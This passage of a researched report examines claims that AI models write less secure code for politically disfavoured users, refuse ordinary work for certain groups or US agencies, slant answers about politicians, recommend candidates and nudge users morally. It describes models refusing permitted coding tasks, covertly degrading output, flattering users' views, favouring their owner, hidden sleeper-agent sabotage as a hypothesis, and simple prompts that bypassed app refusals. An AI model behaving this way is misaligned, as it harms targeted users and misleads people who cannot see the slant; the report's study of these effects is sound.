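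This is weaker evidence against CrowdStrike's finding than it looks. If the true rates were 19% and 27.2%, the standard error with 100 answers per condition would be 5.9 points, and the expected gap would be only 1.4 standard errors. The measured gap would reach the 1.96 standard errors needed for significance about 28% of the time, so the first experiment would probably have found no significant difference even if CrowdStrike was right. With 282 samples per condition and the same rates, the chance of detection would be about 64%, so the last experiment is the most informative of the four, but its scanner is a weakness. *Minimal Prompt Perturbations Lead to Code Vulnerabilities* (Sternfeld, Dolamic and Kucharavy, 2026) reports that the analyser supplied with an earlier version of CyberSecEval could reproduce fewer than a third of that benchmark's own vulnerable samples.

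Kroiz's first experiment also left little room for a trigger to make the code worse, because the judge rated about 85% of R1's programs vulnerable with no trigger present. The gap CrowdStrike found is a 1.6-fold increase in the odds of a flaw. The same increase would raise 85% to 90%, and a test with 100 answers per condition would detect that only about one time in five. A reader of the post first suspected that the judge was flagging safe code, but after going through R1's answers concluded that the code really was that bad.

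The two teams tested the same model and got baseline flaw rates 66 points apart, eight times the gap that CrowdStrike attributes to Tibet. The choice of tasks and the strictness of the judge evidently affect the flaw rate far more than the trigger does. A flaw rate from one test therefore doesn't show how secure a model's code is elsewhere, and the only useful comparison is between users within the same test.

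### Booz Allen's test of five models

In May 2026 Booz Allen tested five newer models, four Chinese and one American. Its report, *What's in America's Code?* (2026), compares the code the models wrote for an unspecified user with the code they wrote for a US government agency. One task was to build an internal console for managing staff accounts. Booz Allen used automatic scanners, pattern searches and model judges to score the code for vulnerabilities.

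Booz Allen also asked the models to build tools for US agencies working on matters sensitive to Beijing, such as a tip line for Chinese whistleblowers. It paired most of these requests with a matching one about Russia, to test whether a model's refusals were specific to China or applied to such work in general. Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software* lists the refusal rates by model.

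| Model | Change in vulnerability score for a US government user | Refusals of US government tasks concerning China |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder | +130% | 54% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | +20% | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | +5% | 8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0 | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −18% | 2% |

The middle column shows how much each model's score changed from its own starting point, so it cannot be compared directly with CrowdStrike's share of vulnerable programs. Kimi had the lowest vulnerability score of all five models, including Claude, so even Booz Allen's results do not support the general claim that Chinese models write weaker code.

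Booz Allen could score only 1,016 of its 3,389 test runs for vulnerabilities because of refusals, according to the technical appendix to *What's in America's Code?* A refusal produces no code, so every comparison covers only the requests that a model accepted, which can distort the result. Suppose a model would write 20 flawed programs out of 100 for either of two users, but it refuses 40 of the second user's requests, all of which it would have handled safely. The second user's measured flaw rate is then 20 out of 60, or 33%, although the model writes no worse code for that user. Refusals can also hide a real difference if the model refuses the requests it would have handled worst. CrowdStrike's figures for Falun Gong have the same weakness.

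Booz Allen does not give the number of programs behind each percentage. It used 27 different descriptions of the user, so if the scored runs were spread evenly, each model had fewer than eight per description, though the company did repeat key tests up to 15 times per scenario. Suppose 15 programs contain an average of three flaws each, or 45 in total. Chance alone typically moves the ratio between two such totals by about 21%, so changes of +20%, +5% and −18% could easily be due to chance. A rise of 130%, from 45 flaws to about 103, would be far outside that range. Qwen3-Coder's result therefore most needs explaining, provided that the number of programs was not much smaller than 15.

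For some tasks, Booz Allen replaced the short description in the prompt with a longer one, and the longer versions differed in more than the user's identity. The neutral version described the model only as a senior software engineer. The American version also mentioned a defence contractor, government security standards, rigorous review and pride in writing "hardened, production-grade code". These additions amount to a request for better security, so comparing the two versions can't isolate the effect of being American. The example Booz Allen prints beside its headline figures uses the short form, which avoids this problem.

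Booz Allen has a commercial interest in the outcome. It is a large government contractor that sells evaluations of AI models, and it uses the findings to argue for banning Chinese models from government work. Its public statements also vary in strength. In its press release, the company said that Chinese models had "produced and obfuscated vulnerable code", which sounds deliberate, but in the study it says it has no proof that anyone introduced the flaws intentionally. In *There are major risks with allowing Chinese LLMs to code*, its webinar about the study, a presenter compared the code to a castle wall with weak mortar and no secret gate.

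Two outside researchers gave Fox News different opinions. Lukasz Olejnik of King's College London said there wasn't enough evidence to verify the causal claims or extend them to Chinese models as a class. He also thought the prompts were unnatural because a real government employee would be unlikely to tell the model that he works for the FBI. Booz Allen replied in the webinar that ordinary developers, especially at start-ups, do mention who their software is for.

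Lennart Heim, a former RAND researcher, found the study credible and its results unsurprising, but suspected that the difference was "probably not that large in practice". He also noted that a coding agent can learn whom it is working for from a licence notice in a file, the kind of cue that Schuster and colleagues had used. This answers much of Olejnik's objection that the prompts were unnatural, but not his complaint about the evidence, which the missing sample sizes support.

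### How code changes for harmless reasons

Differences between users are easier to interpret if we know how much a model's code changes when nothing political is involved. In *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get*, Gupta, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026) tested this with 18 invented developers who varied by nationality (Brazilian, Indian or Spanish), gender and experience. They gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B 1,055 programming puzzles, once for each developer and once with no developer described.

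The study found no pattern in security flaws. Its scanner raised 40 warnings, all of low severity, about some 20,000 programs from Gemini. It raised 916 for GPT-OSS, with between 34 and 71 for each developer and 48 for the neutral prompt. That range is wider than independent warnings would usually produce, but one badly written program can set off several. The study is weak evidence against CrowdStrike's finding, because programming puzzles rarely involve passwords or databases and none of the developers belonged to a political group that anyone might want to harm.

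Other measures of quality did change. Gemini solved fewer puzzles for each of the 18 developers than under the neutral prompt, by 1.54 points on average. Eight of the 18 differences looked significant on their own, but only one remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons, a drop of 3.6 points for a junior, non-binary Indian developer. Gupta and colleagues calculate that without such a correction, 18 comparisons would give a 60% chance of at least one false positive, and CrowdStrike had 120 comparisons.

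GPT-OSS's solve rate, by contrast, was apparently 4.5 points higher on average when the prompt described a developer. Much of this difference is probably due to answers that were cut off, 275 under the neutral prompt and an average of about 203 under the developer prompts. The published percentages fit only if the researchers counted these as failures. Among complete answers, the advantage shrinks to about 1.4 points. The refusals in Booz Allen's results pose the same problem, although this study did not involve politics.

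A typo in a prompt can lead a model to write insecure code. Sternfeld and colleagues randomly altered the instructions for programming tasks, often by a single character, and tested separately whether the code worked and whether it was safe. In one case, they changed "otherwise," to "otherwiseV" in a request for a program that unpacks an archive. The code written from the original request checked that no file could end up outside the chosen folder. The code written from the altered request lacked that check, so a malicious archive could write files elsewhere on the computer.

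The models' ordinary randomness does not explain this effect. Sternfeld and colleagues set the models to give their most likely answer each time, and repeating an unchanged prompt altered the outcome in only 2 of 324 cases. The effect remained when they allowed more randomness, took ten answers per prompt and corrected for the number of tests. Overall, random changes did more harm than good.

Larger edits to requests can shift the average for a whole set of tasks. In *The Language of Security*, Cicalese, Della Porta and colleagues (2026) removed one phrase at a time from 150 requests and scanned the code that three open models wrote. Most removals made little difference, but losing a phrase such as "only if" or "validate" could raise the risk of vulnerable code considerably. With the original requests, 38% of the Python programs by Microsoft's Phi-4 were vulnerable, compared with 45% with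 the shortened ones. (The paper's text says the Python rates fell, but its counts show a rise for all three models.) That increase is nearly as large as the gap CrowdStrike found for Tibet, although removing part of the task is a more drastic change than adding a remark about the user.

Any added phrase might therefore change a model's code, whatever the phrase means. A test of political bias needs to compare "for a Uyghur human rights group" with several harmless phrases of similar length, as well as with no phrase at all. CrowdStrike did test harmless descriptions, such as users based in the United States, and Booz Allen tested a restaurant, a personal blog and a football club, but both companies' headline figures compare the sensitive description with a prompt that had no description.

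### Sabotage, side effect, prompt or noise

Four explanations are possible, and more than one may be true. The first is that somebody trained these models to sabotage the Chinese state's opponents. Sleeper-agent experiments showed that a developer could do this, and Tibetans, Uyghurs and the US government are plausible targets. But much of the code CrowdStrike describes would make poor sabotage. A saboteur wants the victim to install working software with a hidden security flaw, whereas R1 wrote PHP that would not run and an administrator's panel that anyone could open. Refusing nearly half of requests for Falun Gong also draws attention to the bias and leaves the target without code to exploit. The high flaw rate for the Islamic State is also hard to explain as an attempt to protect the Party. Booz Allen found subtler flaws that standard scanners missed, which would suit a saboteur better,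 but models also make subtle mistakes by accident. Heim thought it "pretty implausible" that the developers had planted these triggers on purpose.

CrowdStrike prefers a second explanation, that the weak code is a side effect of political training. Chinese rules require AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that undermines national unity. Training R1 to follow these rules may have given words such as "Uyghurs" negative associations, which may then have affected its behaviour in general, including its programming.

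In a similar effect, called emergent misalignment, training a model to misbehave in one narrow way makes it misbehave in others. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) summarises the experiment by Betley and colleagues that established this. They trained models on insecure code, and the models then gave toxic and harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. Training on secure code did not have this effect. Neither did training on the same sort of insecure code presented as educational, so the code's apparent purpose also mattered.

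CrowdStrike's explanation requires the effect to run in the opposite direction, from political attitudes to insecure code, and to appear only when certain groups are mentioned. Betley's experiment makes that conceivable but did not test it. One test would be to train an open-weight model to speak badly of an invented group, using training examples that contain no code, and then ask it to write software for that group.

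Some indirect evidence supports the side-effect explanation. A side effect would account for both the refusals and the poor code for the Islamic State without a separate plan for each. CrowdStrike also tested a smaller model, which DeepSeek had made by training a version of Meta's open-weight model Llama on R1's answers. Its biases were often more extreme than R1's. A general attitude could plausibly spread through such answers, while a hidden trigger would be less likely to spread unless the answers happened to include examples of it.

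Booz Allen's records suggest a simpler mechanism, that politics distracts the model. When asked for ordinary software for a US agency, some models spent 70 to 150 lines of their visible reasoning on what Chinese policy allowed and then wrote worse code. In a test involving air defence, MiniMax quoted a rule against military work, ignored it, and wrote a program that tried to load six nonexistent software packages. But the reasoning is easiest to see where the effect is small. Kimi also cited Chinese law, yet its code did not get worse for the US government. Qwen3-Coder had by far the largest change but revealed little of its reasoning.

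The third explanation is that the prompts differed in ways unrelated to anyone's politics. The Decoder mentions that there may be less high-quality training code from places like Tibet. Mentioning the government in a prompt can also lead a model to write safer code. In the webinar, a Booz Allen presenter said that Claude wrote more code for a federal agency, probably to meet official security standards, and that the result was safer. So Claude also wrote weaker code for users who didn't say they worked for the government. Few people would call that deliberate harm to private citizens, which is a reason to be slower to infer intent when the difference runs the other way.

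The last explanation is noise. It cannot account for R1's refusals, because the difference between 45% and almost none is far too large. It could account for the figures for DeepSeek V4-Pro, MiniMax and Claude, and may explain a good part of the 8.2 points for Tibet. It is less convincing for Qwen3-Coder. Sternfeld and colleagues found a 30-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-Coder to be the most robust of their three main models to small changes in the prompt, so a general sensitivity to such changes is not an obvious reason for a rise of 130%.

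On this evidence, R1 probably writes somewhat weaker code for groups the Chinese government dislikes, most likely as a by-product of political training. Qwen3-Coder may show a larger drop in code quality for US government users, but somebody without a stake in the result should repeat that test and publish the counts. Of the possible explanations, deliberate sabotage has the least evidence behind it.

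An attacker could exploit these flaws even if they are an unplanned side effect. If the 8.2-point gap is real, R1 would write about 82 extra vulnerable programs in every 1,000 for Tibetan control systems, close to the 80 in the invented example above of a tampered assistant. An intelligence service that has read CrowdStrike's results could look for them.

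## Slanted answers about people and groups

A slanted answer consistently favors or disfavors a person or group, though every statement in it may be true. This makes slant harder to detect than security flaws in code. A scanner can find a missing password check, but any short account of a politician leaves out most of her record, and one answer doesn't show whether the omissions were fair. *The Invisible Editorial Layer* (2026), a paper on undisclosed steering of language models, draws on Entman's theory of framing, according to which a text can influence readers through what it makes prominent, what it presents as the cause of a problem and how it judges the people involved, as well as through the facts it asserts.

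### One mayor, two answers

Suppose four things are true of an invented mayor, Elena Marsh. She balanced the city's budget for the first time in nine years. She closed two of its six libraries. A state auditor investigated a contract that went to her former business partner and found no breach of the rules. She won a second term with 52% of the vote. A user asks an assistant what sort of mayor she is, and it answers:

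> Marsh balanced the city's budget for the first time in nine years, closing two of its six libraries. A state auditor cleared her over a contract with a former business partner, and voters gave her a second term with 52% of the vote.

It could also have answered:

> Marsh faced a state investigation after her former business partner won a city contract, though the auditor found no breach of the rules. She shut a third of the city's libraries and scraped back into office with 52% of the vote. Marsh says she has balanced the budget for the first time in nine years.

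Both answers contain all four facts. A user who got the first would probably think Marsh was competent, while a user who got the second might wonder what the auditor had missed.

*Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), lists 38 techniques of this kind in seven categories. Most will be familiar to newspaper readers.

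The most basic kind of slant is the choice of facts. A shorter answer about Marsh might mention the investigation and leave out its result. With groups, one version of this is presenting the most extreme member as typical, which Phan and colleagues call nut-picking.

The order of facts can slant an answer even when none are left out. The first answer about Marsh opens with the budget, and the second opens with the investigation. Phan and colleagues give the example of a speech that "was received well" but "included several controversial claims". Swapping the two halves of the sentence makes the speaker look better. The first answer also mentions the library closures in the same sentence as the budget, which makes the closures look like something the budget required.

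Wording can imply a judgment without stating it. "Shut a third of the city's libraries" and "closed two of its six libraries" describe the same event, and so do "scraped back into office" and "voters gave her a second term". Labels such as "undocumented immigrant" and "illegal alien" also imply a political position. An answer can even hide who did something through its grammar, for example by saying that two libraries closed without mentioning the mayor.

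An answer can present one person's statements as fact and another's as claims. The first answer about Marsh states the balanced budget as fact, while the second attributes it to her. Mint's *Grok vs GPT on ‘Is Trump fascist?’* describes a real case where a user of X asked Grok and ChatGPT for a hard yes or no. Both answered no. Grok said that Donald Trump did not meet the scholarly or historical definition. ChatGPT said he was not a fascist in the strict historical sense, but added that many political scientists saw fascistic tendencies in some of his rhetoric and actions. Vice President JD Vance called the political bias of some models "absurd". But if many political scientists do hold that view, Grok's answer could be the slanted one for leaving it out. ChatGPT didn't name any of them, so the user couldn't easily check.

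The choice of sources can slant an answer in much the same way. An answer about Marsh that quotes the chamber of commerce will differ from one that quotes the librarians' union, even if both quotations are accurate.

Finally, an assistant can refuse. When Phan and colleagues asked GPT-5.5 to criticise Christianity, it wrote a critique under ten headings and attributed the harms largely to Christianity and its institutions, with some qualifications at the end. When they asked about Islam, it declined to write a "blanket attack" on any religion, then criticised blasphemy laws, theocratic government and extremist movements, and stressed how widely Muslims differ. Either approach would have been defensible if GPT-5.5 had used it for both religions.

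### Errors, flattery and deserved criticism

Assistants get many facts wrong without favouring anybody. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports a study in which Forum AI put more than 3,100 questions to four chatbots. Nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error. If an assistant wrongly says that Marsh got 48% of the vote, the error is evidence of slant only if the assistant's mistakes keep hurting the same people.

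Flattery of the user, which researchers call sycophancy, is easy to confuse with political slant. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) describes an experiment that compared models' answers to questions containing politically loaded terms or assumptions. Loaded assumptions shifted the political stance of all seven models in the main analysis. Loaded terms had a somewhat smaller effect, but in free-text answers they reversed the stance in roughly 8% to 20% of cases, depending on which model did the judging. A conservative and a progressive might each think that a flattering assistant agrees with them, whereas an assistant slanted towards a party favours it whoever asks. A tester can tell flattery from slant by asking the same question in each side's language and in neutral language. If the answers move equally far from the neutral one in both directions, the cause is flattery.

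A harsh answer may also be deserved. Phan and colleagues point out that someone who hates all animals equally has no bias against cats. By the same reasoning, an assistant that calls a corrupt mayor corrupt is not slanted if it would say the same of an equally corrupt mayor from the other party.

### The name-swap test and a politician with a conviction

A name-swap test is a matched-prompt test that changes only the name of a person or group in a request. A tester might ask an assistant 50 times for a 100-word profile of one senator, do the same for a senator from the other party, and compare the two sets of responses for tone, order, sources, length and refusals.

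The test works well when the name ought to make no difference, as in a request to correct the grammar of a letter from either senator, but badly when the two people have different records. If the first senator has a fraud conviction and the second doesn't, an assistant that wrote equally warm profiles of both would pass a simple name-swap test but mislead voters about the first. It could also write equally critical profiles by treating a late expenses form as comparable to fraud, which would be unfair to the second. Phan and colleagues list this kind of false balance as a technique of bias.

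One solution is to invent two politicians with the same record but different parties. Any difference in how the model treats them is then hard to justify. But a model trained to protect one real senator would treat both invented politicians alike and pass the test.

Another approach is to compare real people with similar records. Suppose a tester finds 20 politicians from each party with fraud convictions of similar age and seriousness. The assistant mentions the conviction in 95% of its profiles of one party's politicians and 60% of its profiles of the other's. These invented figures would show a slant without anyone having to decide how differently an assistant should treat a fraudster and an honest person. But 20 matching cases may be hard to find, and people will argue over which convictions are comparable. A president or party leader may have no match at all. The tester can then only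 check the answers against a list, which someone has to write, of facts that any fair profile should include.

### Fifty pairs from left and right

Phan and colleagues ran a name-swap test on current models, and it has this difficulty. They matched 50 subjects associated with the left with 50 associated with the right, such as Barack Obama with Ronald Reagan and gun control with Second Amendment rights. For each pair, they asked models to describe or argue how good, bad, right or wrong each subject was, using five wordings, for a total of 1,000 paired requests per model. GPT-5.5 judged the answers.

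The judge gave two scores. Sentiment consistency measures how similar the rhetoric and framing are across the two answers in a pair. Helpfulness consistency measures how directly and fully the model answers. Grok 4.1 Fast did best of the leading models, with 47% for sentiment and 88% for helpfulness. GPT-5.5 scored 38% and 76%, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 39% and 64%. Grok 4.3, a later version of Grok, had the lowest sentiment score of these models, 25%.

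The names of these scores are somewhat misleading. The helpfulness score is an average over all answers, so a model that consistently refused every request from both sides would score near zero. The sentiment score measures how far paired answers diverge, but not which side they favor. It also depends heavily on how the request is worded. Grok 4.3 scored 47% when asked to write a paragraph and 7% when asked to "tell me" how good or bad something was.

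Some of the divergence is also warranted. The pairs include Karl Marx with Adam Smith, and the left-wing streamer Hasan Piker with the far-right activist Nick Fuentes. Fair criticism of each person will use different facts, and probably a different tone. Scoring pairs of answers about the same subject would help show how much of the divergence is ordinary variation. The differences in refusal and detail are more convincing evidence of slant, since there is little reason for a model to argue against one religion but refuse to argue against another.

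Phan and colleagues call the pattern covert manipulation, and CAIS (2026) uses similar language in its public summary. The researchers measured a difference between paired answers but did not trace it to a decision by any developer. The difference is covert mainly in the sense that a user rarely sees both answers in a pair.

Their work does show that an intentional slant would be easy to produce. To get training examples, they instructed four models to answer ordinary requests such as "Tell me about Nancy Pelosi" with a hidden left-wing or right-wing spin. A judge found a strong difference between the two versions in 94% to 99% of pairs from Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.3 and Claude Opus 4.7, but in only 12% from GPT-5.5. An operator could therefore slant many answers with a system prompt and no training. However, the judge saw both versions side by side, so the result doesn't show whether a reader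 who saw only one would notice the spin.

Reducing slant also took little training. After training on about 1,000 prompts, the small open-weight model Qwen3-14B rose from 21% to 62% for sentiment and from 52% to 95% for helpfulness. But the training rewarded answers halfway between the left-wing and right-wing versions. A halfway answer may be about right for the senator with a fraud conviction, where one version plays down the conviction and the other dwells on it, but it is wrong when only one version is accurate.

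### Naming a candidate

Convovo, a design studio led by the Cornell professor Tapan Parikh, asked OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and Grok 4.7 whom to vote for in the 2026 US midterm elections. *AI也有政黨傾向？* (林, 2026) describes the method, based on Convovo's published code and data. On 21 October, the team asked each model three times about each of 479 races, with web search on. The question named the race but didn't list the candidates. According to IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races*, it asked for one name and told the model not to "hedge, waffle, or list both sides without deciding".

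| | GPT-6.1 Sol | Grok 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | 1,437 | 1,437 |
| Refusals | 313 | 375 |
| Chose a Democrat or Republican | 1,111 | 1,038 |
| Of these, chose the favoured party | 1,082 Democrats (97%) | 952 Republicans (92%) |

Across all 1,437 answers, GPT recommended Democrats 75% of the time and Grok recommended Republicans 66% of the time. The difference between the models is far too large to be due to chance.

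The test shows which way each model leans and how reliably, but the strength of each preference is less clear. A model that only slightly preferred one party in every race, and always named the candidate it preferred, would choose that party 100% of the time. The test also doesn't show how much a model's lean would affect an ordinary answer about a candidate's record. Party wasn't the only influence on the choice. Parikh found Grok more likely to recommend a Democrat when the Republican faced a serious controversy, such as sexual harassment allegations.

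Much of the difference appeared in how the models searched. GPT more often looked for candidates' positions on healthcare and abortion, while Grok focused on immigration, taxes, crime and energy. GPT sometimes searched for the Democrat but not the Republican. Grok cited a Christian conservative voter guide in 39% of its answers and the site of Turning Point Action, a conservative campaign group, in 23%. It also cited nonpartisan sites such as Ballotpedia. GPT often relied on Wikipedia, the Associated Press, Axios and Reddit.

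Parikh then switched search off and supplied the candidates' names for a sample of 30 races. GPT chose 24 Democrats and one Republican, and declined five times. Grok chose three Democrats and declined 27 times. He concluded that GPT's preference is in its weights and that Grok's comes from its searches. The conclusion about GPT is reasonable because its preference persisted without search. The conclusion about Grok is weaker because, in a larger test of all 479 races without search, Grok refused all three times in 441 of them, leaving few choices from which to judge its preference. As 林 notes, the version without search also changed two things at once, the access to search and the information about candidates.

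Each request to Grok also contained about 1,240 extra tokens, the small pieces of text that models process, which the researchers had not written and could not see or remove. These tokens might only describe the search tool, or they might include instructions about politics, and nobody outside the company can tell which. Convovo therefore found a difference between the models but no proof of intent.

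When the researchers put the same question to the ChatGPT and Grok apps, both refused. They had run the main test through each company's application programming interface (API), which lets other businesses send requests to a model from their own products. An app adds the company's own system prompt, tools and safeguards, and often the user's stored memories. Phan and colleagues tested the effect of a system prompt alone. When they added the even-handedness instructions that Anthropic publishes for its Claude app, Claude Opus 4.7's sentiment score rose from 39% to 51%, but its helpfulness fell from 64% to 52%.

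OpenAI objected that the API doesn't reflect what people experience when they ask ChatGPT questions, which is a fair reason not to apply the 97% to ChatGPT's users. But Parikh found that simple prompts could bypass the apps' refusals, and the recommendations then largely matched his earlier results. The refusals seem to hide the preference without removing it. They also don't protect people who use another company's assistant built on the same model, unless that company adds its own safeguards.

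### ChatGPT in voters' own accounts

Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) avoided this problem by testing ChatGPT in real users' accounts. Between 31 October and 3 November 2026, its researchers recruited 160 users in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine, which all had competitive Senate races. A browser extension sent questions from each person's account about the candidates' positions, the administration, local election news and how to vote. It sent each question twice with ChatGPT's memory on and twice with it off. The repeats showed how much the answers varied even when the memory setting stayed the same.

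Two model judges, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, rated each answer from −3 (favours the Democrats) to +3 (favours the Republicans). They received the four answers in random order without being told which ones had used memory, although personalisation might sometimes have made this obvious.

For most questions, memory had little or no effect on slant, and when it did have an effect, it was only somewhat more likely to favour the user's party. The difference in slant between answers with and without memory was 0.12 standard deviations larger than the difference between two answers under the same setting. That is about a tenth of a point on the seven-point scale. (A standard deviation measures how widely the ratings typically spread.) With memory on, answers also moved 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's party. Compared with the answer without memory, 19% of answers with memory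 were at least a point closer to the user's party, and 14% were at least a point further away.

ChatGPT backed a candidate outright in only two of its 576 replies to requests for voting advice, both with memory on. Memory didn't make the cited sites lean further left or right, or change the tone towards the candidates. The researchers think the slant came from what the answers emphasised. The order in which answers named the candidates offers some support that doesn't depend on model judges. With memory on, the share of answers to Democrats that named the Republican first fell from 56% to 48%. For Republicans, it fell from 59% to 56%, which could be chance.

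These results are preliminary, and the more detailed ones need caution. The shift for Republicans was not statistically clear on its own. The researchers also report larger shifts for Democrats on voting advice and for Republicans on local news. But these are two of eight comparisons (four kinds of question for each of two parties), and eight independent comparisons would have a 34% chance of producing at least one false positive.

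The audit found that ChatGPT's answers differ depending on who is asking, which is closer to flattery than to campaigning for either party. It could not have detected a slant that every user gets, because that slant would appear with memory on and off and cancel out in the comparison. Users can switch memory off, so the feature isn't secret, but they can't easily tell from an answer that memory has changed its emphasis.

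In NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026), Rafael Batista of Johns Hopkins University said a chatbot might select points that reinforce the way someone already leans, "so you leave more confident, without necessarily learning more about the world". Whether this changes how people vote is a separate question.

### Do developers choose the slant?

One view is that assistants mostly reflect the people who use them and the text they learn from and search. Princeton's results fit the claim about users. NPR reported a case where sources mattered. A West Virginia voter asked ChatGPT to compare two Senate candidates on immigration, and it listed several positions for the Republican, Shelley Moore Capito. The comparison was lopsided because, as ChatGPT explained, her Democratic opponent, Rachel Fetty Anderson, had published less detail. NOTUS's *Democrats Are Getting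 Some Answers to Their Chatbot Problems* reports that in the Georgia race, chatbots kept returning to the Democrat Jon Ossoff's pages, which researchers described as detailed and clearly labelled. The same research found that chatbots presented the Republicans' economic argument more coherently.

Other people can exploit this dependence on sources. Slashdot's *Are AI Chatbots Spreading Misinformation to US Voters?* (2026) quotes a September 2026 Politico article by two analysts at NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites. They chose 12 partisan sites that pose as independent local newspapers, six on each side, and asked seven chatbots about candidates and issues the sites had covered. The chatbots cited such a site in 48.2% of 168 answers and mentioned that the source was partisan in only one. ChatGPT cited these sites most often, in 70.8% of its answers, and Grok least often,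 in 29.2%.

The questions came from the sites' own coverage, so the rate for ordinary political questions is probably much lower. The chatbots cited left-leaning sites about three times as often as right-leaning ones, but the analysts said this might be because the progressive sites publish far more. In this case, the people who run the sites acted with intent and concealment, and the figures don't suggest that the developers wanted to help them. Chatbots also aren't necessarily worse than search engines. In a test of foreign propaganda, NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) found that chatbots mostly cited state-aligned media about as often as search engines linked to it, and failed less often overall.

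Even owners who want a conservative assistant have had trouble getting one. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* describes a Washington Post test in which GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of cases and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 70%. Grok also leaned left more often than not, as did Arya, which the company Gab sells as a conservative alternative. Gab is unlikely to have chosen this. But Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both sides in 93% of cases, so a developer can evidently avoid one-sided answers.

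The opposing view is that developers choose the slant, or could. Tech Policy Press' *Chatbot voting advice could help and harm voters* says that a model can inherit prejudices from its training data, but also that its owner can decide to promote a party. *AI company insiders can bias models for election*, an essay on LessWrong, describes how that decision might come about. A politician could offer a company bribes or exclusive contracts, or threaten it with harmful regulation. An influential person inside the company could silence staff by threatening to fire them and let only a loyal group access its models. The essay doesn't establish that anyone has done any of this.

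Grok's praise of Elon Musk in November 2025 looks like the clearest sign of an owner's influence. Uren (2025), in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, reports that Grok's answers described Musk as fitter than the basketball player LeBron James and better at resurrection than Jesus Christ. The bias towards its owner is obvious without a name-swap test. But the praise doesn't prove that anyone ordered it, because Grok had searched for Musk's opinions that July, apparently without being told to. The praise was widely ridiculed, so it didn't work as concealed influence. More worryingly, Uren infers that it casts doubt on Grok's answers where the truth would hurt Musk's interests. Users would find a mild slant in those answers much harder to notice.

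Part of the intention behind the slant in Chinese models is public, because it appears in the government's rules for AI services. The clearest measurement of how a Chinese model treats a disfavoured group is still the high rate at which DeepSeek-R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong in CrowdStrike's test. Uren quotes some of the model's visible reasoning, which describes Falun Gong as "a sensitive group" and raises the possibility that helping might be against policies. R1's refusals included an apology but not that reason, so the rule was hidden from anyone who read only the answer. How far DeepSeek trained R1 to produce this particular result is unknown.

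CrowdStrike measured whether R1 would help Falun Gong, not what R1 tells other people about it. Tests built around American politics can't measure this either, because a model could treat Obama and Reagan alike and still repeat Beijing's account of Xinjiang. In the test by Phan and colleagues, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 33% for sentiment and 79% for helpfulness, within the range of the American models, but none of the 50 pairs involved Uyghurs, Tibetans or Falun Gong.

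The best evidence that developers affect the slant is how much it changes between versions. Phan and colleagues also tested older models, and found that OpenAI's helpfulness score fell from 87% for GPT-5 to 51% for GPT-5.2, then rose to 76% for GPT-5.5. The text on the web can't have changed enough to explain this, so the company's training decisions probably do. Those decisions may not have been about politics. A developer that makes a model more cautious about every sensitive subject will lower its helpfulness score, and may never check whether the model refuses one party's supporters more often.

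## Moral nudging: when advice becomes steering

Moral nudging is when an assistant influences what people consider right through how it frames or drafts something, without arguing openly. It can do this without mentioning a politician or a party. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein coined "nudge" for any feature of the setting in which people make a choice that predictably changes what they do without forbidding an option or significantly altering their incentives. In a cafeteria, for example, people tend to take whatever food is closest. Similarly, a hurried reader may give most weight to whatever comes first in an assistant's answer.

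Many nudges are harmless because people can see them and guess their purpose, as with the graphic warnings on cigarette packets. On one philosophical account, manipulation is influence that somebody intends and hides, so that people don't know whose reasons they are acting on. It doesn't require a false statement and can even lead to a better decision. By that standard, a moral nudge from an assistant is manipulation only if someone at the developer or operator meant it to work unnoticed. A nudge that arose by accident in training can still change people's views and should be corrected, but it isn't grounds for accusing anyone of manipulation.

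Someone who asks an assistant for moral advice, such as whether to report a colleague for fiddling expenses, knows that the reply is advice. If the assistant argues openly for reporting him, the user can examine the reasons and reject them. The user can also see when the assistant refuses on principle to help forge a receipt, and can go elsewhere. But the assistant can also nudge the user less visibly, for example by describing at length what the fraud costs the firm without mentioning what dismissal would do to the colleague's family.

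### Where the nudge comes in

Suppose a man asks what to consider before moving his mother, who has dementia, into a care home. Two answers could list the same considerations and still influence him differently because of their order. If the answer opens with what children owe their parents, the later points about cost and safety may read like excuses, whereas opening with his own health and marriage may make his duty to her look like one item among many.

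He then asks what care homes charge, and the assistant adds that many families regret not trying care at home first. Unrequested moral remarks like this are the easiest nudges to notice because they don't answer the question.

Next he asks the assistant for a letter to his sister about their mother's care. The draft could say "We owe it to Mum to keep her at home" or "We need an arrangement we can all live with". These start from different moral positions, and he may well send whichever one the assistant writes. For *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) asked 1,501 British adults to write paragraphs about political issues and then edit an AI version until it reflected their opinion. Participants changed the AI's paragraph only 23% of the time, mostly in small ways, and preferred it to their own in 63% of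 cases. Default wording matters even more in a policy. If a manager asks for rules on compassionate leave and the draft covers only "immediate family", that limit applies to every employee, even though the manager may not have noticed it.

Finally, the man asks how to stop feeling guilty. An answer full of tips for coping with guilt implies that he has done nothing wrong. This is probably the hardest nudge to spot, because the answer contains no moral statement for him to disagree with.

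### Experiments with moral advice

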